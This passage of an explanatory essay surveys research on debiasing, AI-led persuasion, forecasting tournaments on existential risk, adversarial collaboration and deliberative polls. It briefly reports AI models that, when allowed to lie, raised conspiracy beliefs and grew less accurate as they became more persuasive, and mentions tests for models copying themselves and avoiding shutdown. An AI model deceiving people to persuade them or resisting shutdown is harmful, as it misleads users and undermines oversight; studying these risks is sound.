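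Asking people to be objective did little, but considering the opposite made their judgements much less biased. Participants who wanted to be fair apparently thought they already were, as research on the bias blind spot would predict. They seem to have needed to know what to do differently. Another experiment, on how people test their first impressions of someone's personality, had a similar result.

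This is better evidence of debiasing than a change of opinion would be, because the experiment included both sides and the instruction favoured neither. But participants answered soon after receiving the instruction, so the experiment cannot show whether they would use the method unprompted a month later. The method also assumes that people should judge a study's quality regardless of its result, which is disputed.

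A related exercise can backfire if it is too demanding. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) studied hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that it was bound to happen. Asking people to list ten ways that things could have turned out differently made this bias worse. The participants struggled to think of ten, and seem to have concluded that no other outcome had been likely.

### Paying for accuracy

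Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) paid Americans small sums for correct answers to factual questions on which Democrats and Republicans usually differ. The payments reduced the gap between the parties' answers by more than half. When the researchers also paid a smaller sum for answering "don't know", the gap fell by about 80 per cent.

These participants learned nothing new, so they must already have known the less convenient answer, or known that they were unsure. Without payment, some were probably giving answers to support their side rather than saying what they believed. If so, paying them mostly showed that people were less biased than they had seemed.

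When Rathje and colleagues (2023) paid Americans for correctly judging whether news headlines were true, partisan bias fell by about 30 per cent, mainly because people became more willing to accept true headlines that suited the other party. Asking participants to pick out headlines that their political allies would like had the opposite effect and made them less accurate. Thaler also rewarded accurate judgements but still found political bias, so payment does not remove it. Researchers also cannot pay people today for correctly predicting a technology's effects by 2060, because no one can yet check those predictions.

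### Affirming people's sense of worth

If people resist evidence because it threatens their identity, making them feel secure in some other way might help. In experiments by Cohen, Aronson and Steele (2000), participants who first wrote about an unrelated personal value, such as friendship, were less biased in judging evidence that challenged their views on capital punishment or abortion.

The result has not held up well for political topics. *Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior* (2022), by Lyons, Farhart and colleagues, brought together studies by separate research teams that used different writing tasks and measured different outcomes, including factual beliefs, policy attitudes and evaluations of news sources. The teams consistently found little effect. Self-affirmation may still help some people in some situations, but it is not a dependable treatment for disputes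 over technology.

### Asking people to explain how a policy works

Most people think they understand complicated things better than they do. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013), Fernbach, Rogers, Fox and Sloman asked people to explain in detail how a policy would produce its effects. Participants then rated their understanding lower and reported more moderate attitudes. Listing reasons for their position had no such effect. The method seemed ideal for technical subjects, since few people could explain, for example, how a carbon tax changes what a power company builds.

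Later studies did not find that explaining a policy moderates people's positions. In *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (2021), Crawford and Ruscio report three preregistered replications with 306, 405 and 343 participants. People again rated their understanding lower after trying to explain a policy, but their positions were no more moderate. In *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism* (2024), Walker, Zhang and Cheng tested 5,139 people in Hong Kong on more controversial policies. Those who explained their understanding of a policy took more extreme positions.

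Even if the original result had held up, moderation would be an odd measure of good reasoning. An extreme view can be right, as it was for people who wanted asbestos out of schools. Learning how little one knows about a policy can help in other ways, such as in deciding whether to look up the facts before voting.

### Making the figures easier to read

Many people misread a contingency table because they compare the raw counts. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, tried to prevent this with number lines, which teachers use to help children with fractions. Each group gets a line of the same length, coloured green for the share of good outcomes and red for the share of bad ones. In the parking-permit example, the clerks' line would be 78 per cent green and the AI system's 83 per cent, so the viewer can see which did better without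 doing any division.

The researchers gave 1,000 American adults fictional data about either a ban on carrying concealed handguns or a skin cream. Of those who saw the data on number lines, 56 per cent interpreted it correctly, compared with 43 per cent of those who saw a table. The abstract describes this as 75 per cent greater accuracy, but 75 per cent is the rise in the odds of a correct answer. Accuracy rose by 13 percentage points, or a little under a third. Guessing would have produced 50 per cent, so people did worse than chance with the table, which the researchers had designed to mislead, and only slightly better with the number lines.

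Number lines helped people as much with the skin-cream data as with the gun-control data, but did not detectably reduce the influence of people's politics on which gun-control results they read correctly. The number lines corrected an arithmetical mistake that people on all sides make. People who saw the table after the number lines read it correctly 50 per cent of the time, so some of the benefit may have carried over, but everyone in this comparison saw the same data twice within minutes.

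*Motivated Numeracy*, a conference poster by Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson (2023), reports a more hopeful result. People's first conclusions from figures on a polarised topic fitted their ideology, but this bias dropped significantly when the researchers simplified the problem. This makes sense if people rely on their opinions when they cannot work out the answer, as many of Hemesath and Tepe's participants seem to have done. It is still unclear whether simpler figures reduce bias or only error.

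Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, tried to change how people work through immigration data by giving them an exercise in active reasoning. They recruited 746 people, far fewer than planned. They found that people used their numerical skill less when the evidence went against their views, but numerate people were not more polarised. They do not claim in the abstract that the exercise helped.

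### Changing the messenger

People who distrust an argument from an opponent may listen to it from someone like themselves. Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2008), in *Biased Assimilation, Polarization, and Cultural Credibility*, tested this in the second nanotechnology experiment. About 800 Americans read one argument for suspending nanotechnology development until scientists had studied the risks, and one for continuing in the meantime. Each argument came with a photograph of a fictional university expert and a list of books that hinted at the expert's values. One had supposedly written *Why Big Government Doesn't Work*, another *People Before Profit!*

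When an egalitarian expert wanted to suspend development and a hierarchical one wanted to continue it, egalitarian and hierarchical readers disagreed more than people who had read the same arguments without names. When the experts swapped positions, egalitarians became the group more favourable to development. When each kind of expert was equally likely to argue either side, the difference between the two groups practically disappeared.

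The arguments were the same after the swap, so readers were not simply judging them more fairly. A company could use this method as easily as a health agency, by hiring a spokesman its critics would like. Mixing the experts is more defensible, because it stops people from treating a position as belonging to their side. With mixed experts, readers still disagreed about nanotechnology, but no longer along cultural lines. The differences were small throughout, usually a fraction of a point on a six-point scale, and the researchers measured them only once, in the same session.

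### Changing what the evidence seems to imply

Solution aversion might also work in reverse, so that a more attractive solution makes people doubt the problem less. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues tested this idea in an experiment on climate engineering, reported in *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*. They gave about 3,000 people, half in the United States and half in England, an article based on real climate studies. The article said that carbon dioxide would stay in the atmosphere longer than scientists had thought, and that the planned limits on emissions would not prevent disaster.

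Before reading the article, participants read one of three news stories. In one, scientists called for stricter limits on emissions. In another, they called for more investment in climate engineering, such as machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air and vessels that make clouds more reflective. The third was about paying for traffic lights. The researchers expected hierarchical individualists to accept the article more easily if the proposed response was new technology instead of more regulation.

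People with opposing values disagreed less about the article's validity after reading the climate-engineering story than after reading the emissions story, but about as much as people who had read about traffic lights. The study is therefore better evidence that a call for stricter limits can increase division, as it did among Americans, than that reading about climate engineering can reduce it. The gap in how worried the two cultural groups were about climate change did not differ significantly between the stories.

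Reading the climate engineering story instead of the emissions story led hierarchical individualists to give the article more credit and egalitarian communitarians to give it less, by a similar amount. Kahan and colleagues count this as a success because they wanted to remove an influence that divides people, without pushing anyone towards a particular answer. That is a reasonable aim, but agreement alone does not show that people judged the article fairly. The egalitarians may have been correcting a tendency to accept bad news about industry too readily, or they may have disliked climate engineering and marked the science down for it.

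In the experiment, hearing about climate engineering made people slightly more concerned about the climate. Some scholars had feared it would make them complacent.

### Conversations with AI systems

Psychologists have often explained belief in conspiracy theories by motives, such as a need for certainty or a wish to feel special. If that is right, evidence would do almost nothing to change believers' minds. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected instead that believers had never heard a good enough reply to their own reasons. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Some then discussed it for three rounds with the language model GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed to persuade them that it was false. The others talked to the model about an unrelated topic. The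 conversations lasted about eight minutes.

In the first study, belief in the theory fell by 16.8 points more than in the comparison group on a 100-point scale. In the second, it fell by 12.3 points more. These drops were about a fifth of the belief's original strength. In the first study, 27 per cent of those who had discussed their theory no longer leaned towards believing it, compared with 2 per cent of the comparison group. The effect had not faded two months later, and most debiasing studies have a much shorter follow-up.

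These results count against the idea that motives make people immune to evidence. They better fit Kunda's view that people give up a conclusion when they can no longer justify it. Motives may still have mattered, since belief fell by only about 6 points among participants who rated the theory as most important to their worldview.

Who delivers the message seems to matter less here than it did in the nanotechnology experiment. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) describes a later study in which beliefs changed whether or not people recognised that they were talking to a machine, so the arguments apparently caused most of the change.

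But the same technique can make people believe false things. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) found that several leading models, when allowed to lie, could substantially raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it. Participants whom a model had misled rated it as more informative, and trusted AI more, than those whose false beliefs it had corrected. Telling the models to give only accurate information greatly weakened their ability to mislead, and a later correction could undo the effect. People had evidently not become better at telling good arguments from bad ones, since whether their beliefs became more accurate depended on which side the model argued.

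In disputes over technology, it is often less clear than with most conspiracy theories which change of view would bring people closer to the truth. In *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI* (Xi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), 813 people in China discussed their worries about genetically modified food with a chatbot based on DeepSeek-V3. On a seven-point scale, their average attitude towards the food rose from 3.77 to 4.62, and their willingness to eat and buy it rose from 3.59 to 4.61. Tailoring the conversation to both a person's background and their fears added about 0.2 points to the change in attitude, mostly among people who already saw little risk. Tailoring it to only one of these made no reliable difference.

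These changes look larger than those from the three weeks of genetics lessons, but the Chinese study had no comparison group that didn't talk to the chatbot about modified food, so some of the change could come from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to find. The researchers took the second measurement straight after the conversation. They could trace 88 per cent of the chatbot's factual claims to credible sources. The attitude score also combined views on safety, economic value, the environment and ethics. Facts about safety give someone good reason to change their view of safety, but less reason to change whether they find modified food morally acceptable.

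*Tailored Truths* (2025) studied AI persuasion on both sides of various questions, many about technology, including self-driving cars, laboratory-grown meat and the genetic engineering of unborn babies. Some of its methods used made-up statistics. Men's attitudes changed by about 0.6 points on average and women's by about 1.0. Reliance on false claims may be a wider problem. According to an expert comment published by Science Media Centre Spain, two large studies of political persuasion found that AI systems tended to give more inaccurate information as they became more persuasive, although neither showed that the inaccuracy was what persuaded people.

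One approach is to warn people in advance. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), participants who read a short warning before a model tried to change their views gained some protection against persuasion. But ignoring everything a chatbot says also protects against persuasion, so a warning makes people fairer only if it helps them resist bad arguments more than good ones.

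*DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes a way to tell whether people have been informed or merely persuaded. Participants discussed policy proposals with one of six AI models. The study then compared how their attitudes changed with the changes in earlier deliberative polls, in which members of the public had discussed the same proposals after balanced briefings. If the changes match, the model has probably influenced people much as a fair discussion would. This is a better standard than agreement with the experimenter, provided the polls were fair.

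### Whether any method makes people use principles more consistently

These experiments measured beliefs, attitudes, support for policies or how people judged evidence. None tested whether people apply a principle like precaution evenly to technologies they like and dislike. Correcting a factual error doesn't necessarily change how someone applies a principle. The campaigner in the wheat example could fully accept the field trials' finding of no crossing with wild grasses and still demand ten years of data on the wheat but none on the fungicide.

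Considering the opposite comes closest to addressing the selective use of principles, because the standard by which people judge a study is a kind of principle. Lord, Lepper and Preston's participants applied strict standards to one study and lenient ones to the other, and the instruction to consider the opposite made them more even-handed. The nearest evidence for moral principles comes from veil-of-ignorance reasoning, which brought older and younger people closer to agreement about who should get a ventilator. But this reasoning may replace one principle with another instead of making people apply their own more evenly.

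An experiment could test whether a prompt makes people apply precaution more consistently. Supporters and opponents of gene-edited crops would say how many years of safety data they would require for a new wheat and for an old fungicide whose safety is as poorly documented. Before answering, half of them would consider whether they would make the same demand if it delayed a product they wanted. If the prompt works, supporters and opponents who received it should differ less than those who did not in how much more data they require for the wheat than for the fungicide. The researchers would need to repeat the questions some weeks later with two different products and no prompt, because people who have just noticed an inconsistency can correct that one answer without changing how they judge other products.

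## What has worked and failed in changing how disputes are conducted

Lawyers in court don't have to be impartial, because the rules give each side a turn and leave the verdict to someone else. People who disagree about a technology can also try to rely less on one another's fairness by running studies together, putting forecasts on record, letting randomly chosen citizens decide, or committing to a rule before they know the facts.

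### A tournament with prizes for persuasion

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were a mix of experts on dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI, and superforecasters, who have an excellent record on short-range questions. They made forecasts, exchanged arguments online and could earn money for persuading others.

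According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 1 per cent. The two groups disagreed most about AI, and few people changed their minds.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this would be puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence as Bayesians, but less so if they were looking for confirmation, and did so more freely on questions that nobody would score for decades. In support, they point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. That pattern could also arise without motivated reasoning, since someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only once it surpasses people should expect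 little harm soon and much more later.

The format may also have made persuasion harder. Participants who commented on the announcement complained of long comment threads, hastily written notes and replies that took more than a week. One suspected that strong team identities had made both sides stubborn.

### The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute then tried a more intensive method called adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree carry out a joint study using methods and tests they agreed on in advance. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes one that ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023.

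The institute recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for a million years. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters and the other two were experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts. They were suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. The concerned group therefore came largely from one social network, where many people already took AI risk seriously.

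Participants read background material, made forecasts and debated in writing and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent.

Even the concerned group's small movement owed little to the debate. Three of the six members who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. There was no comparison group that skipped the debate, so nobody can tell how much the estimates would have changed without it.

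### The search for questions that would move both sides

The institute also asked participants to look for cruxes, which are questions, usually with an answer due by 2030, that would change their estimates of the long-run risk as much as possible. Let $C$ be a catastrophe and $Q$ an event that might happen by 2030. A consistent forecaster's estimates must satisfy:

$$P(C) = P(Q)\,P(C \mid Q) + P(\text{not } Q)\,P(C \mid \text{not } Q)$$

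In words, today's estimate is the average of the two estimates the person might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. The institute illustrates this with two imaginary forecasters, each with a different crux that is about as informative as the better ones participants found:

| | Concerned forecaster | Sceptical forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate today | 25% | 1% |
| Chance that the event happens | 20% | 20% |
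| Estimate if it happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Estimate if it does not | 29.7% | 0.41% |

The first event would be reassuring and the second alarming. If the alarming event happened, the sceptic would more than triple their estimate, but it would still be far below the concerned forecaster's.

One of the best cruxes for both sides was whether METR, which tests AI models, or a similar group would find that a model had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would move them. The concerned participants would be reassured if years of progress produced no such finding. But the institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

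The two groups also tended to find different questions informative. The concerned participants wanted to know how AI safety research would turn out, while the sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power. Near-term economic effects, a common subject of public debate, mattered little to either group.

The institute suggests that people who disagree this much are unlikely to find a decisive question, because they would already disagree less if one existed. But two people could agree that a certain test would settle the matter and still be far apart because they expect opposite results. The failure to find such a test in this dispute shows that the disagreement has many parts or concerns events after 2030.

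### Why the two sides barely converged

The institute considered four explanations. The first was that people had not made an effort or had misunderstood each other. The institute found moderate evidence against this, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The second was that the groups expected different things by 2030, but this explained little of the gap.

Different expectations about the longer run explained more. Both groups thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included other severe harms, such as a collapse in human well-being, the concerned group's estimate was 40 per cent and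 the sceptics' was 30 per cent. These estimates were close partly because the question counted more outcomes as bad.

Finally, participants started with different views of the world. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants thought of how often the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, had led to the extinction of others. They also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

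The institute cited Kunda but left open whether motives played a part. One result is suggestive. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. People protecting their place in a group would behave like this, but so would people who see a trusted peer's change of mind as a sign of new evidence. The institute thought the second explanation more likely but could not tell which was right. The lack of convergence is not itself evidence of a motive either, because people have little reason to change their minds when they hear an argument for the second time.

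*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), published in *Risk Analysis*, presents the project as a study of the method's limits. The project did narrow down what the dispute is about, though Koçak and colleagues point out that they reached much the same account from podcasts, without months of the experts' time. The project also found a possible agreement about policy. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that governments should respond to a 1 per cent chance of losing most of humanity exactly as they would to a 25 per cent chance. If other sceptics agree, the two sides could support the same precautions without agreeing on the probability.

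Scientists who have tried the method on narrower questions are more satisfied with it. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 projects. Most found the work harder than an ordinary project but thought the results were better. They rarely abandoned their theories, though some learned under what conditions each side's predictions held. One said of people's minds, "They just open them a little wider." All 29 had finished or nearly finished their projects, so the survey provides little evidence about collaborations that end early.

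In one adversarial collaboration, Bowes and colleagues (2025) ran two preregistered studies with 6,181 Americans to test whether people on the right, people at the political extremes or neither group were slower to change their beliefs in response to evidence. They concluded that the answer depended on the question. This result is less exciting but probably more reliable than what either camp might have published alone.

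### Scoring the forecasts

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reports that both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table shows the average probability they gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
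|---|---|---|
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group did better than a simple forecast of no change.

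Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. By October 2026, AI had already solved hundreds of important open problems (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). However, the median forecast was close to the result for most of the 2025 benchmarks covered in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

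Such scores can settle who was right about the speed of progress, and some people have taken them into account. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a panel that rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, in 2025 and again nine months later. The superforecasters had been more wrong about AI and appropriately changed their ratings more, raising their average from 7.50 to 7.89, while the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

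But a very capable AI may be safe or dangerous. In the same survey, 70 per cent of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years. In the tournament, people's accuracy on short-range questions was almost unrelated to how much long-run risk they saw.

Waiting will not settle the dispute over the risk either. If there is no catastrophe by 2100, someone who estimated the risk at 0.12 per cent will have given that outcome a 99.88 per cent chance, and someone who estimated it at 20 per cent will have given it an 80 per cent chance. The ratio of those probabilities is only 1.25, so the outcome would be weak evidence for the sceptics' estimate. A catastrophe would be very strong evidence for the concerned group's estimate, but it would come too late to be useful.

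It is also unclear whether the numbers mean much. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people gave extinction estimates about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends ranges instead of single probabilities where ignorance matters more than chance. For example, if a die has a star on one side and might have one on each of three others, the chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six, and giving a single number would hide how little we know.

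Still, a rough number on record is harder to adjust later than a word like "serious". In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who helped run both projects, says policy debates are full of implicit forecasts, but people seldom state the belief they start from.

### Citizens decide about two reactors

Most citizens have less at stake in a technology than the people who make it or campaign against it. In a deliberative poll, organisers draw a random sample of the public, give them balanced information and time to discuss it, and then survey their opinions.

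In 2017, South Korea used a panel of randomly selected citizens to decide whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. President Moon Jae-in, who had promised to make the country nuclear-free, had stopped construction when it was 28.8 per cent complete and had cost $1.4 billion. After an outcry, he referred the question to the public. According to Participedia, an online collection of case studies in public participation, a committee surveyed 20,000 people, chosen to match the population by region, sex and age. From the 5,981 who were willing to take part, the committee drew 500 at random in proportion to sex, age and opinion on the reactors.

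Over 33 days the participants studied a 70-page book and 11 online lectures. Supporters and opponents each wrote a chapter, and the committee reversed the order of the two chapters in half the copies. Experts checked the numbers in the chapters but not the arguments. The participants then met for three days of presentations, questions and discussion in small groups.

In the end, 59.5 per cent of the 471 who voted wanted construction to resume, but 53.2 per cent also wanted the country to use less nuclear power in the long run. These views are compatible, since finishing a reactor costs less than building a new one. Matsui (2020), in *Nuclear Policy Decision Making and Deliberative Democracy*, reports that support for both positions grew during the process. In a Japanese poll in 2012, the year after the Fukushima disaster, deliberation instead increased support for abolishing nuclear power.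 The method evidently doesn't always favour one side, although the Japanese sample was much less representative.

Critics object that whoever organises a deliberation can steer it. Some thought that Moon had pressured the participants to vote against the reactors by halting construction first, but the participants did not do so. Others complained that time was short, and participants agreed that an hour was not enough for nine or ten people, especially when they spent part of it composing a joint question. The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) adds that local residents had too little say. A random national sample contains few people who would live beside the reactors, so it may be impartial partly because most of its members do not bear the risk.

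The choice of activities may also affect opinions. *Deliberative Effect and Opinion Changes*, a statistical study of the same poll, found no overall push in either direction, but televised debates were associated with a shift towards cancelling the reactors, and debates between experts with a shift towards finishing them. If these correlations reflect real effects, an organiser could favour one side by scheduling more of one activity, even if every speaker were honest.

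Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has held similar events on AI, with comparison groups that did not deliberate. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* listing, participants in one experiment became more supportive of using AI in decisions after learning about particular uses. The result depends on which uses the organisers picked, just as opinions of nanotechnology depended on whether people read about consumer goods or pollution monitoring. The concern about framing is greater for the lab's 2026 forum on AI agents because companies such as Microsoft take part, according to Stanford CDDRL.

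### Commitments made before the facts are known

The campaigner in the wheat example decided that two years of trials was too short only after he saw the results. If he had signed a statement beforehand that two years would be enough, he could still have changed his mind, but everyone would have noticed.

The cruxes in the AI project work partly this way. Participants recorded how much they would change their estimates if METR found dangerous abilities, so in 2030 anyone can compare what they said with what they do. Preregistration applies the same idea to research. A scientist who has published an analysis plan cannot quietly try ten others and report the one that worked, which is one reason the preregistered replications of the policy-explanation experiment were so informative. But scientists can still argue about what a result means. One scholar surveyed by Isch and colleagues thought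 the data had vindicated his own team and that the other team was "slow to come around".

Moon's government made this kind of political commitment when it said before the deliberation that it would follow the result. The citizens then voted against his decision to stop construction, and he let it resume. The case is impressive because he did not want that outcome, though keeping his word also freed him from an unpopular decision.

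AI companies have published limits on themselves, with mixed results. Anthropic's safety policy required stronger safeguards for any model that could substantially help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025 the company applied these safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached that threshold. The requirement took effect without proof of danger, as a precautionary rule should. But it called only for better security and filtering, and the company still released the model.

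Anthropic's pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks would have been far harder to keep, and the company later removed it. OpenAI planned for pressure from rivals by stating in its 2025 framework that it may relax its requirements if one of them releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI is open about this exception, but it allows one reckless company to lower the standard for others.

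These are only a few cases, but they suggest that people more readily keep advance commitments when they lose little by doing so. If so, people are most likely to break a promise when they are most tempted to find reasons for breaking it, unless someone else can enforce it.

### Cost, participation and selective principles

The four methods differ in what they demand of people and in what they can bring to light:

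| Method | Main cost | Who takes part | Selective use it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial collaboration | Weeks of experts' time | Volunteers on both sides | Standards of evidence that shift after a result |
| Scored forecasts | Small for each question, but years of waiting | Anyone who makes a checkable claim | Little, since scores test facts and not principles |
| Deliberative poll | Large-scale recruitment and teaching | Citizens who accept an invitation | Double standards that opponents point out in debate |
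| Advance commitment | Little to write, possibly a great deal to keep | Volunteers, or anyone a regulator can oblige | A rule that its author drops or rewrites |

Forecasting has recently become much cheaper. According to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, but AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. It is still unclear how well they do on less ordinary ones, such as what would happen if a government adopted a certain policy. Because an AI forecaster is cheap and has no career in the industry, it could be useful to both sides if they trusted it. Deliberation can be expensive in less obvious ways. The owner of the Korean reactors expected the three-month pause to cost about $88 million, according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*.

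Getting people to take part is harder, because those whose reasoning most needs checking can stay away. When South Korea later held a deliberation on storing spent nuclear fuel at the Wolseong power station, civic groups in nearby Ulsan boycotted it. Asia Business Daily's *Review Committee* reports that the organisers insisted the process was fair, but even a fair process can do little to settle a dispute when one side is absent.

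Governments can require companies to take part in some procedures, such as a regulatory analysis or an outside review. A regulator could go further and ask everyone who wants to testify about the gene-edited wheat to state, before the trials begin, how many years of data they would require for the wheat and for the fungicide it would replace. The agronomist would have to say whether unmeasured effects on wild plants count as zero for both products. If the campaigner asked for ten years of data on the wheat and none on the fungicide, he would have to explain the difference before he knew which answer would help him.
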